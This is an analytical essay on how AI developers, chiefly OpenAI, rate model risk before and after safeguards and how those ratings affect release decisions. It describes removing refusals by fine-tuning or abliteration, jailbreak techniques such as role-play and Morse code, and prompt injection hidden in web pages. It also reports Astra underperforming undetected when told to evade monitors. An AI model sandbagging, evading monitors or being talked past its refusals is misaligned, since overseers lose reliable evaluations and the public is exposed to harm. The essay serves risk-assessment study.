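# Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk ratings, and whether safeguards should count in deployment decisions

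## What a risk rating measures and where safeguards enter it

Companies that build large AI models usually rate how much severe harm a new model could cause before they release it, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for its own models, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer uses the rating to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards (measures that lower the chance of harm). To rate a model, testers give some version of it questions and tasks, and the results depend heavily on which version they choose.

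A model can score very differently with and without its safeguards, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. OpenAI released the model for anyone to download in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports its results on Gryphon Free Response, a set of questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The questions require long written answers, which a second model grades against detailed rubrics. Human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and that copy scored above the experts.

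The zero describes what an ordinary user gets by typing in a question, while the higher score describes what a skilled attacker could get out of the same download after some extra work. Both measurements are sound and relevant to whether the model should be released, so a developer who reports only one leaves out something important. Beating the experts on one test doesn't settle the release decision either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers looked at a wider set of results and concluded that even the retrained copy fell short of the level of danger at which OpenAI requires special safeguards.

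### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. They store what the model has learned. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University interviewed for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your dealings with it.

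Most of a model's knowledge comes from a first, very long round of training on text. Developers then train it further on how to behave. This later stage includes refusal training, in which the developer gives the model harmful requests and reinforces the responses that decline them. The model learns to refuse but keeps the knowledge of chemistry or biology that an answer would have drawn on.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Someone else can use the same technique to reward a model for answering requests it used to decline. Because the model learned to refuse through training, more training can remove the refusals. A quicker method, which hobbyists call abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under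 the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, so a person who wants a model without refusals may not have to make one. The count doesn't measure how many people use these models, or for what.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task when asked once may pass with a web browser, more time to reason, or better software for tracking its progress. OpenAI therefore tells its testers to use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. Even then, it treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, because outsiders will keep finding better methods after release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish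 tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

### Capability and risk

Elicitation measures capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw it out. Risk is how likely and how severe harm would be, given who has access to the model and what stops them from causing harm. Suppose a developer gives one copy of a model to a dozen vetted scientists and puts an identical copy on a public download page. Both copies have the same capability, but the public one carries more risk because some people who download it may want to do harm, and nobody is watching them.

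OpenAI's framework lists three kinds of claim a developer could make about why malicious users will not cause severe harm with a capable model. The first is that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for instance because it refuses and resists attempts to change its answer. The second is that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large. The third is that the developer has given access only to people it has reason to trust. A developer can make any of these claims about a model that remains fully capable, which is why OpenAI writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the residual risk.

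Release decisions already turn on this distinction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown the capability to be absent, and they relied on the safeguards instead. A more recent case is Astra, which OpenAI placed at "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity in September 2026. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company explained that the model could, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. It prepared the model for release all the same, with stronger safeguards. (The framework itself is in motion: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*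 (2026) announced that the company would revise it.)

The risk then depends on how well the safeguards hold, which also depends on how hard people try to get past them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its November update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, which makes *p* about 7%. A tester who tried each attack once would see the safeguards hold about 93% of the time and might be satisfied. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures. The update also gives the figure alongside results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, so it is only a rough guide to how often a user can talk a model out of refusing. Still, it is reason enough to ask how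 many attempts the attackers had when safeguards score well.

### Four versions of one model

A tester can examine the same underlying model in at least four versions.

A pre-mitigation rating is based on a model without its safeguards, usually a helpful-only model, which almost never refuses. A developer makes a helpful-only model to see capability without refusals in the way, for example by taking the finished model and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This doesn't undo data filtering. If the developer removed dangerous documents from the training text at the start, the helpful-only model has never seen them either. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, so every version of that model, including the retrained copy, began from the filtered text. The pre-mitigation rating of such a model therefore reflects the effect of data filtering but excludes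 the other safeguards.

The released version is the model as users receive it, with the developer's safety training intact. Testing it gives a post-mitigation rating, which measures risk with safeguards in place. OpenAI gave its models both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings under the first edition of its framework, in 2023. How much the released version's scores differ from the helpful-only model's depends on the questions. The questions in Gryphon Free Response are openly about biological threats, so refusals reduce the score to zero. The released gpt-oss rarely refused on tests involving ordinary laboratory problems, so refusals hid little of its capability there.

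A hosted model can also be tested as released, inside a monitored service, so the test covers more than the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection, including safeguards that block requests and monitoring that continues after release. Testing such a service means finding out whether the filters catch harmful requests that the model would have answered, and how soon someone notices a user who keeps trying. The provider can also act on misuse it detects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, some in ways that could support work on biological weapons. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

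The last of these models is the worst fine-tuned variant, the most dangerous one that an attacker with stated resources could make from the released version. It goes beyond the helpful-only model because the attacker can train it to be better at the harmful task as well as remove its refusals. The retrained gpt-oss was an attempt to build this variant. The result depends on the attacker's data, computing power, skill and time, so these must be specified. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing. An attacker with a weekend and one rented processor would produce a weaker model, and one with better biology data might produce a stronger one.

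### Which safeguards a user can remove

How much each of the four versions matters depends on the form of access. Someone who can only type requests to a hosted model can't use its most dangerous fine-tuned version unless the weights leak, and downloading the weights lets a user bypass the monitored service. The table compares four common safeguards across three forms of access. Two of these safeguards are data filtering, which removes dangerous material from text before the model is trained on it, and account checks, which establish who a user is before granting access.

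| Form of access | Refusal training | Data filtering | Monitoring | Account checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | Cannot remove it, but can sometimes get round it | Cannot remove it, but can paste in missing information | Cannot remove it | Cannot remove them |
| Fine-tuning a hosted model | Can often remove it | Can teach back some of what is missing, within the provider's limits | Cannot remove it | Cannot remove them |
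| Holding the weights | Can remove it | Can undo it only by supplying the missing knowledge | Absent: the model runs on the user's own machine | Absent, except for any check before the download |

The middle row falls between open and closed models. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online interface. The customer sends in examples and gets a private, altered version that still runs on the provider's computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that this fine-tuning can override a hosted model's guardrails. The provider can still inspect the training examples, watch what the altered model does and shut it down. A rating for such a customer would therefore be wrong if it assumed either that refusals were intact or that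 there was no oversight.

In the bottom row, the word "can" covers people with very different abilities. Fine-tuning the largest open models takes expertise and a lot of computing power, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. But one competent team can remove the refusals and upload the modified model, which people without those skills can then download. This weakens the argument that refusals on an open-weight model will at least hold back the unskilled. Refusals still offer some protection against casual or accidental misuse by people who use the official version unmodified, but much less against someone who knows that a modified version exists.

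Cappos's statement to CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" is right for monitoring and nearly right for refusal training against a determined attacker, but it does not hold for data filtering. If a model never learned something, removing its refusals cannot reveal that knowledge, and an attacker has to find the material and supply it to the model. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences now available, but warn that a user can still give the model dangerous documents to work from.

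### Two questions for any rating

A developer therefore has to decide which version of a model to rate. Tse and colleagues would base that choice on how the model is released. They would rate an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it through fine-tuning, and a hosted model as the provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should likewise match their methods to the access that users will have, and fine-tune the model if the company plans to release the weights. The framework also calls for a new assessment when access changes, for instance when the company opens a hosted model to fine-tuning. However, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the documentation of open-weight models and found that developers seldom report any test of what happens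 when someone tampers with the weights.

The developer also has to decide which safeguards should count towards the rating. It could count every safeguard present on the day of release, count only those that the expected user cannot remove, or give partial credit to a safeguard that stops some users and not others. This choice can greatly affect the rating. Refusal training can lower the released model's score on a test like Gryphon Free Response from above the experts' score to zero, but it may not change the rating at all if the rating is based on the worst fine-tuned variant.

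## How OpenAI's 2023 scorecard rated models with and without safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set up a scorecard with one column for a model's risk before mitigations and another for its risk afterwards. Each column had its own rules. OpenAI replaced the scheme about sixteen months later, in April 2025, and rejected the method behind the post-mitigation column.

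### Four categories and four levels

The framework tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk. Cybersecurity meant help with breaking into or disrupting computer systems, and CBRN meant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Persuasion covered a model's power to change what people believe or do. Model autonomy covered acting without supervision, for instance by renting servers, earning money or carrying out AI research. A fifth row, "unknown unknowns", was a placeholder for dangers nobody had yet identified.

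The scorecard rated each category low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN, low meant that a model was about as useful to a would-be weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. Medium meant that it gave real help to experts trying to make a known weapon. High meant that someone with only an introductory biology course could make a known weapon with the model's help, or that an expert could use it to devise a new kind of threat. Critical meant that anyone could use it to make a known weapon, that an expert could use it to create a new agent that was both deadly and easily spread, or that the model could do the laboratory work itself once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI described these boundaries as speculative. A high rating in any one category was enough to trigger the framework's rules.

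### The same tests on two versions

The pre-mitigation column was meant to capture what OpenAI called the "worst known case". Testers would use the model without any mitigations and write prompts to get its best performance. They would also fine-tune copies for particular misuses, so the CBRN rating could rest on a copy trained to be good at weapons questions. The column therefore measured risk beyond that of a helpful-only model, close to that of the worst fine-tuned variant. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, and whenever the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods, had more than doubled.

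For the post-mitigation column, testers would repeat the evaluations on the model with its safety measures in place. OpenAI expected this rating to be lower than the pre-mitigation rating in most cases, and regarded it as the "net output" of its combined capability and safety work.

The framework included a sample scorecard with invented results. Persuasion and autonomy fell from medium risk before mitigation to low risk after it, and the other categories were low both times. In the autonomy example, the model could finish some jobs on the freelancing site Fiverr with help from people and software, but its success rate dropped to zero after mitigation. Neither change would have affected a release decision, because OpenAI could already release a model rated medium.

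### What each score triggered

The pre-mitigation rating determined the security requirements. If a model reached high in any category, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to strengthen its defences against theft by the time the model reached that level. A thief who copies the weights can remove the refusals and escape the monitoring, so the post-mitigation rating doesn't measure the risk from a stolen model. Possible security measures included limiting access to a short list of named people, and running the model only where users could send it requests without obtaining the weights. The second measure would rule out an open-weight release, although the framework didn't discuss open weights directly.

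OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or below. The table shows the main combinations.

| Before mitigation | After mitigation | Hardened security | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Not required | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Medium | Required | Allowed | Allowed |
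| High | High | Required | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Critical | High | Required | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Critical | Critical | Required | Not allowed | Only work that improves safety |

For a model rated critical before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

Safeguards affect release in only some of these rows. A model rated medium before safeguards can be released with or without them, but one rated high can be released only if OpenAI concludes that the safeguards have lowered its risk to medium. The decision to release a high-rated model therefore depends on how OpenAI reaches that conclusion.

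### The persuasion example

OpenAI's framework includes an example of such a case. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, reports that a newly trained model has reached high risk for persuasion, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, accepts the evidence. OpenAI then may not move towards release until mitigations bring the risk back to medium. It must also secure the weights against the people most likely to want them, in this case probably foreign disinformation groups. The team and the advisory group agree on mitigations, the company's leadership approves the plan, and the board, which could overrule that decision, lets it stand. The team keeps testing the model and finds that its risk is still high without the mitigations and medium with them. An outside auditor confirms this, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and OpenAI releases the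 model.

The drop from high to medium is hard to explain. Under the framework's definitions, a model rated high can write material as persuasive as the work of someone who changes opinion across a whole country. A model rated medium is about as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. The example doesn't specify which mitigations would lower the rating. If they consist of training the model to refuse political requests, the model will produce persuasive material less often, but whatever a user does manage to extract will be as good as before. The levels describe how good the model's help is, and refusals mostly change how often a user gets it, so it isn't obvious why a model that usually refuses but occasionally gives high-level help should count as medium.

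In a second example, about cybersecurity, the team discovers a much better way of prompting its models and now forecasts that one still in training will reach critical within six months. Training has to stop until mitigations are in place that would hold the model at high. The forecast changed because testers had become better at drawing out what models could do. That is a sensible reason to change it, but it also means that the accuracy of a pre-mitigation rating depends on how well testers can elicit a model's capabilities.

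### The published ratings

OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its major models. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, dates the GPT-4o card to August 2024 and the card for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, to December 2024. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion. Both models must have been rated low for autonomy and cybersecurity, because OpenAI later described other models as the first to reach medium in those categories.

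OpenAI published three more system cards within a month in early 2025. One covered o3-mini, a small reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) described an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, and another card rated GPT-4.5, the company's largest language model at the time (OpenAI, 2025).

| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
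|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

The 2023 template had two columns of ratings, but the scorecards for GPT-4.5 and deep research had only one. The web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* lists one level for each category, with the post-mitigation rule for release underneath, and the deep research scorecard has the same layout. According to the o3-mini card, the Safety Advisory Group rated the pre-mitigation model and then gave the released version the same levels, "to err on the side of caution", so one rating could stand for both.

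Copying the pre-mitigation rating was a striking choice, because the released o3-mini reliably refused the long biological-threat questions that the pre-mitigation version answered well. Based on that test alone, the group could have argued for a rating of low. Giving the refusals no credit didn't affect whether OpenAI could release the model, since it could release a model rated medium whatever its safeguards. If the pre-mitigation model had been rated high, copying that rating would have blocked the release, and the group would have had to decide how much credit to give the refusals.

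Under the 2023 rules, the difference between the two ratings could change the outcome only if a model was rated high or above before mitigation and medium or below afterwards. OpenAI never seems to have faced such a case. In April 2025 it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had so far not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that these limits had given it confidence to release them. It also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described the new Capabilities Reports as what OpenAI had formerly called the Preparedness Scorecard. That fits the published record, in which the scorecard reported on capability and added little about safeguards.

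This is OpenAI's own account, and it depends on the pre-mitigation tests having been thorough. The blogger thezvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that they weren't. He found many of o1's scores implausibly low and complained that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the o1 it released. Implausibly low scores are weaker evidence than high scores on a better test would be, so this doesn't establish that o1 should have been rated high. But OpenAI's models were getting closer to that rating anyway. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have meant a high rating.

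### What a repeated test measures

Models received nearly the same ratings with and without mitigations, but their test scores sometimes differed greatly. On the long biological-threat questions, deep research without mitigations or web access scored above 20% at every stage. The released version scored 0% on all the stages that involve physically producing and spreading an agent, because it refused to answer.

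That zero is weak evidence of what the model knows. Suppose a model would answer a share *c* of the questions correctly if it tried, and refuses a share *r* of them regardless of difficulty. Its score is *c*(1 − *r*). If it refuses every question, *r* is 1 and the score is zero for any value of *c*, so a model that knows nothing about biological weapons gets the same score as one that knows everything about them. The test then measures only *r*, and only for the exact wording of its questions, but a determined user who is refused will try a different wording.

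OpenAI's tests on radiological and nuclear weapons had the same problem. Ten experts held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation o3-mini and rated how dangerous its help was. They initially rated eight conversations high, though reviewers later downgraded all eight. OpenAI then gave the prompts from those eight to the released model, which mostly refused, and all its responses were rated low. But the experts had no reason to disguise what they wanted when they wrote those prompts, because the pre-mitigation model would answer nearly anything. The repeated prompts therefore show that the released model usually refuses plain requests. To learn whether a determined expert could get past those refusals, OpenAI would have had to let the experts question the released model themselves and keep trying.

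OpenAI did have evidence about persistent users, but reported it in a different part of the cards. It tested its models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. GPT-4.5 responded safely to 99% of a set of human-written jailbreaks. On another test, which counts only the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each request, it responded safely 34% of the time. Outside testers also got round some of deep research's refusals with role-play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. These attacks covered harmful requests in general, so they don't give a success rate for biological weapons. But because they sometimes worked, a score of 0% on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence that nobody could get an answer.

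Where the questions don't provoke refusals, repeating the test is also uninformative, because the two versions of a model had been through different final rounds of training. A gap between their scores reflects every difference in that training as well as chance, and only part of the gap is due to safeguards. On a set of questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, o3-mini scored 18% before mitigation and 23% after. When OpenAI asked o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, to find part of the Ebola virus's genetic sequence online, it scored 0% before mitigation and 100% after. These higher scores don't show that safety training made the models more dangerous.

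Comparing a model before and after mitigation can still be informative when the test is itself an attack of the kind the safeguard is meant to stop. OpenAI hid malicious instructions in web pages to see whether deep research would obey them. In one text-only version, where the attacker tried to make the model give "hacked" as its answer, the attack succeeded about 4% of the time before mitigation and never in 197 attempts afterwards. But OpenAI expected real attackers to use more advanced methods than its test did.

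In 2025 OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by repeating capability tests. In its list of changes to the framework, it criticised "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" and promised to assess each safeguard more thoroughly. The criticism is sound, and the problem is worse when a company wants a good rating, because it could bring its post-mitigation score to zero by training the model to recognise and refuse the kinds of questions its testers ask. thezvi had pointed to this general weakness early on in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, where he wrote that the framework relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

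### The worst case after mitigation

The framework also called for testers to look for the "worst known case" in the post-mitigation model. It specified that fine-tuned versions counted in pre-mitigation testing but not whether they counted in post-mitigation testing, and whether they were included could determine the rating.

If testers are allowed to fine-tune the released version, they can remove its refusals, often with little effort, and its score will rise to roughly the pre-mitigation level. Refusal training could then never lower a model's rating from high to medium, though it could if testers were only allowed to send prompts. Unlike its 2025 successor, the framework had no rule for matching the test to the access users would have.

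Its wording gives some support to the stricter reading. When explaining the risk categories, OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning might draw out more of a model's capabilities and that its evaluations would include models enhanced this way. It didn't limit this to the pre-mitigation column. By 2025, though, the company's system cards for o3-mini and deep research used "worst known case" only for pre-mitigation risk, and the post-mitigation model was the one it had launched. The Safety Advisory Group gave both versions of o3-mini the same levels, which had much the same effect as assuming that someone would strip out the refusals, but the group presented this as caution, not as a test result.

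An early forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, welcomed much of the plan but called it "clearly underspecified" and noted that all its evaluations were illustrative. This was a fair description of a document labelled a beta. The published cards later supplied many of the missing evaluations but did not settle how hard testers should attack the safeguards.

### Mitigations that fit neither column

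The two columns depend on testers being able to examine a model with its mitigations off and then on. Refusal training more or less allows this, since OpenAI can train one version to refuse and another to comply. But the framework's list of possible mitigations also included redacting training data and restricting a model to trusted users, which testers can't turn off and on in the same way.

OpenAI's system cards for o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 all list the filtering of CBRN material from the training data as a mitigation. But OpenAI described its pre-mitigation models as differing from the released ones in their later training, so the supposedly unmitigated scores already reflected the filtering. Turning off a model's refusals doesn't restore the removed material. To test a model without the filtering, a developer would have to train a second one on the unfiltered data, at something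 like the full cost of the first.

If filtering keeps a model at medium when it would otherwise have reached high, the pre-mitigation column shows medium and the requirement for hardened security never applies. This is reasonable for theft, because a thief would get the filtered model too. But the column no longer shows how dangerous the model would have been without safeguards, and comparing it with the post-mitigation column can't show how much the filtering achieved. A developer that filters well could end up with the same two ratings as one whose model was never going to learn much biology.

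The framework named restricting access to trusted users as a possible way to bring a model back from high to medium. But this lowers risk without changing the model's capability, so repeating the capability tests would give the same score. To lower the rating because of restricted access, the Safety Advisory Group would have had to set the test aside and judge how carefully OpenAI chose its users and what they were likely to do. Monitoring has the same problem, unless the testers attack the whole monitored service and record how quickly someone stops them.

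How OpenAI grouped these measures added to the confusion. Its February 2025 update listed trusted access as a "containment" measure, a category that deals with who can get hold of a model. It listed data redaction, refusals and usage monitoring as "deployment" measures, even though redaction, unlike monitoring, still works on stolen weights. Two months later, the second version of the framework kept data filtering with refusal training but gave monitoring and trusted access their own headings.

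## How separate judgements of capability and safeguards replaced the two scores

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped giving its models separate scores before and after mitigation. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company first assesses what a model can do without safeguards. If those capabilities are dangerous enough, it then judges whether the safeguards planned for a particular release are adequate. Each judgement has its own report, and safety training counts only in the report on safeguards.

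### The Capabilities Report

The Capabilities Report covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further study. In each remaining category, OpenAI kept two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. In biology, High means the model gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. Critical means it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself once connected to the right equipment.

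OpenAI compares what a novice can do with a model's help to what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model isn't judged less capable when other companies release similar ones.

Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they start with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The group can decide that the model hasn't crossed it even if a test score is above the indicative threshold.

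For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of a biology test on Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The test has 156 questions about what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures. The indicative threshold was 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, adjusts its scores by dropping the questions a model refuses. If OpenAI did the same, Astra refused about 24% of the questions, since 1 − 48.4/63.5 ≈ 0.24. Both scores are above the threshold, so the refusals didn't affect whether Astra crossed it.

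Refusals could have lowered scores in the tests for Critical, which cover areas where OpenAI has often trained its models to refuse, so OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version. On predicting how mutations change the working of a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On predicting how well three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. This is much better evidence than the zeros in the 2023-style tests, because refusals can't explain why the helpful-only model fell short. However, OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary and said setting them was difficult.

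A test without refusals can still mislead if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under Version 2, testers should either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. Because Astra was instructed to do this, the result doesn't show that it held back on the biology tests.

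### The Safeguards Report

Once a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safeguards Report must list the ways the planned deployment could lead to harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence of how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. To address malicious users, the company can argue that they cannot get dangerous help from the model (robustness), that it will catch them in time (usage monitoring), or that it has given access only to people who won't misuse the model (trust-based access). One of these arguments can be enough for a given route to harm, so a model that refuses nothing could in principle go to a trusted laboratory.

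OpenAI tests each safeguard in a way that suits it. To test robustness, it hires attackers to try to get round the model's refusals and records how much they had to spend to succeed. To test monitoring, it can measure the share of misuse the monitors catch, the time it takes to fix a newly found jailbreak, and whether a tester can open a given number of accounts undetected. To test trust-based access, it can widen the group of users in steps and watch for abuse. Monitoring and restricted access counted for little in the 2023 scheme, but under version 2 OpenAI can credit each on its own evidence.

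The report must also cover misaligned models, meaning models that cause harm without any malicious user telling them to. Possible arguments include evidence that the model follows human instructions and values, oversight that stops harmful actions, and limits on what the model can access. OpenAI requires such safeguards before it widely uses a model with High cybersecurity capability inside the company, but High capability in self-improvement triggers only tighter security.

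The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so the person who accepts the residual risk also has a say in who advises on it. Outside experts test the safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and can find suitable testers.

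### When users can change the model

Version 2 contains two short provisions about users who can alter a model. Under one, testers should tailor their elicitation to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Testers try to match what a skilled attacker could get from a hosted model with good prompts and supporting software, and for an open-weight model they also have to match what that attacker could get by retraining it. OpenAI removes the effect of refusals from the capability tests in both cases, so the extra fine-tuning mainly adds skill at the dangerous task.

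The other provision concerns models already in use. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model or publishes its weights, it has to assess the model again when the change means that an existing report no longer reasonably applies. Suppose a hosted model is rated High in biology and its Safeguards Report relies mainly on monitoring. If OpenAI then published the weights, it couldn't monitor people running the model on their own computers, so it could hardly argue that the report still applied. Opening the hosted model to fine-tuning is less clear-cut, because monitoring would continue but the model might stop refusing some harmful requests. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases.

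OpenAI is less strict about its own fine-tuning. When it fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has grown significantly. This is sensible for routine updates, because OpenAI knows what it trained the model on, but it doesn't know what other people will do with a model they download.

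The framework mentions fine-tuning attacks in its guidance on measuring capability, but not in its guidance on measuring robustness. The evidence it suggests for robustness is attacks by testers, counts of jailbreaks found in use, public bounties and benchmarks. For an open-weight model, if the fine-tuned copy stays below High, as OpenAI concluded for gpt-oss, the company can release the weights without relying on safeguards. If the copy reaches High, OpenAI needs safeguards that work on someone else's computer. Of the safeguards the framework lists, the most likely to help are filtering the training data and "unlearning", which tries to erase specific knowledge from a finished model. The framework doesn't rule out releasing the weights of a High model, but it says little about how to justify it.

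### Whether "high risk" releases were new

Before version 2, OpenAI's limit of medium applied to the post-mitigation rating, so a model rated high before mitigation could ship once safeguards had lowered its rating, as in the framework's own persuasion example. In version 2, "High" describes what the model can do without safeguards. Some press reports in April 2025 treated version 2 as a loosening because OpenAI would now release "high risk" models when it had previously stopped at medium, but they were comparing a rating without safeguards to one with them.

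The rule did change in other ways. In 2023 safeguards had to bring a model down to a level with a written definition, though that definition suited capability better than safeguards, whereas in 2025 they have to minimise the risk "sufficiently". The new rule is stricter, as written, at the top of the scale. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could have released even a model rated critical before mitigation if safeguards brought it down to medium. Under Version 2, the company must halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

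So the press was wrong that OpenAI had only now allowed itself to release models with high capability, but it was still reasonable to worry that the test for releasing them had become vaguer.

### What counts as sufficient

The objection to "sufficiently minimize" is that nobody outside OpenAI can tell when the company has failed to do it. The framework doesn't state a tolerable probability of disaster, how many attempts an attacker should need, or what share of misuse the monitors must catch. Two groups of advisers could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions while both following the rule. The framework has indicative thresholds for capabilities, many of which OpenAI publishes, such as the 36.4% in the troubleshooting test, but there is no comparable figure for safeguards.

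In OpenAI's defence, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed to have introduced stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework does tell staff to choose, for every safeguard, a way of measuring how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" that it has to reach. A single number for all releases would also be hard to defend. The resources an attacker needs to beat a refusal and the reliability of a list of trusted customers are measured in different units, and a company may need less of one if it has more of the other.

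This answers the charge that there is no standard, but largely fails to address the complaint about outsiders. OpenAI chooses the efficacy thresholds itself, and the framework doesn't require it to publish them or to fix them before seeing the results. OpenAI promises to release information about the safeguards on models beyond High, but may summarise or redact it. A reader can therefore see that a safeguard has improved without knowing whether it met the threshold. The old scheme wasn't much better, since nobody could say how reliable a refusal had to be to turn a high rating into a medium one. OpenAI could address most of the complaint by publishing each efficacy threshold before testing begins.

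### When a rival releases a comparable model

Version 2 lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The argument is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Once anyone can download a model that helps with a certain kind of cyberattack, OpenAI's model protects fewer people by refusing to help with it.

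OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that the rival's release has happened. It may then relax its requirements only if three conditions hold:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The requirement to have more protective safeguards than a rival is weakest when the rival is most careless. If another company has published the weights of a dangerous model with no lasting safeguards, almost any filter on a hosted service is more protective. The deployment decision then depends on a judgement about overall risk, which is difficult because a second model may be easier to use than the first, more reliable, or available to many more people. And if five developers each decide that their own release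 adds only a little risk, the five releases together may add a lot.

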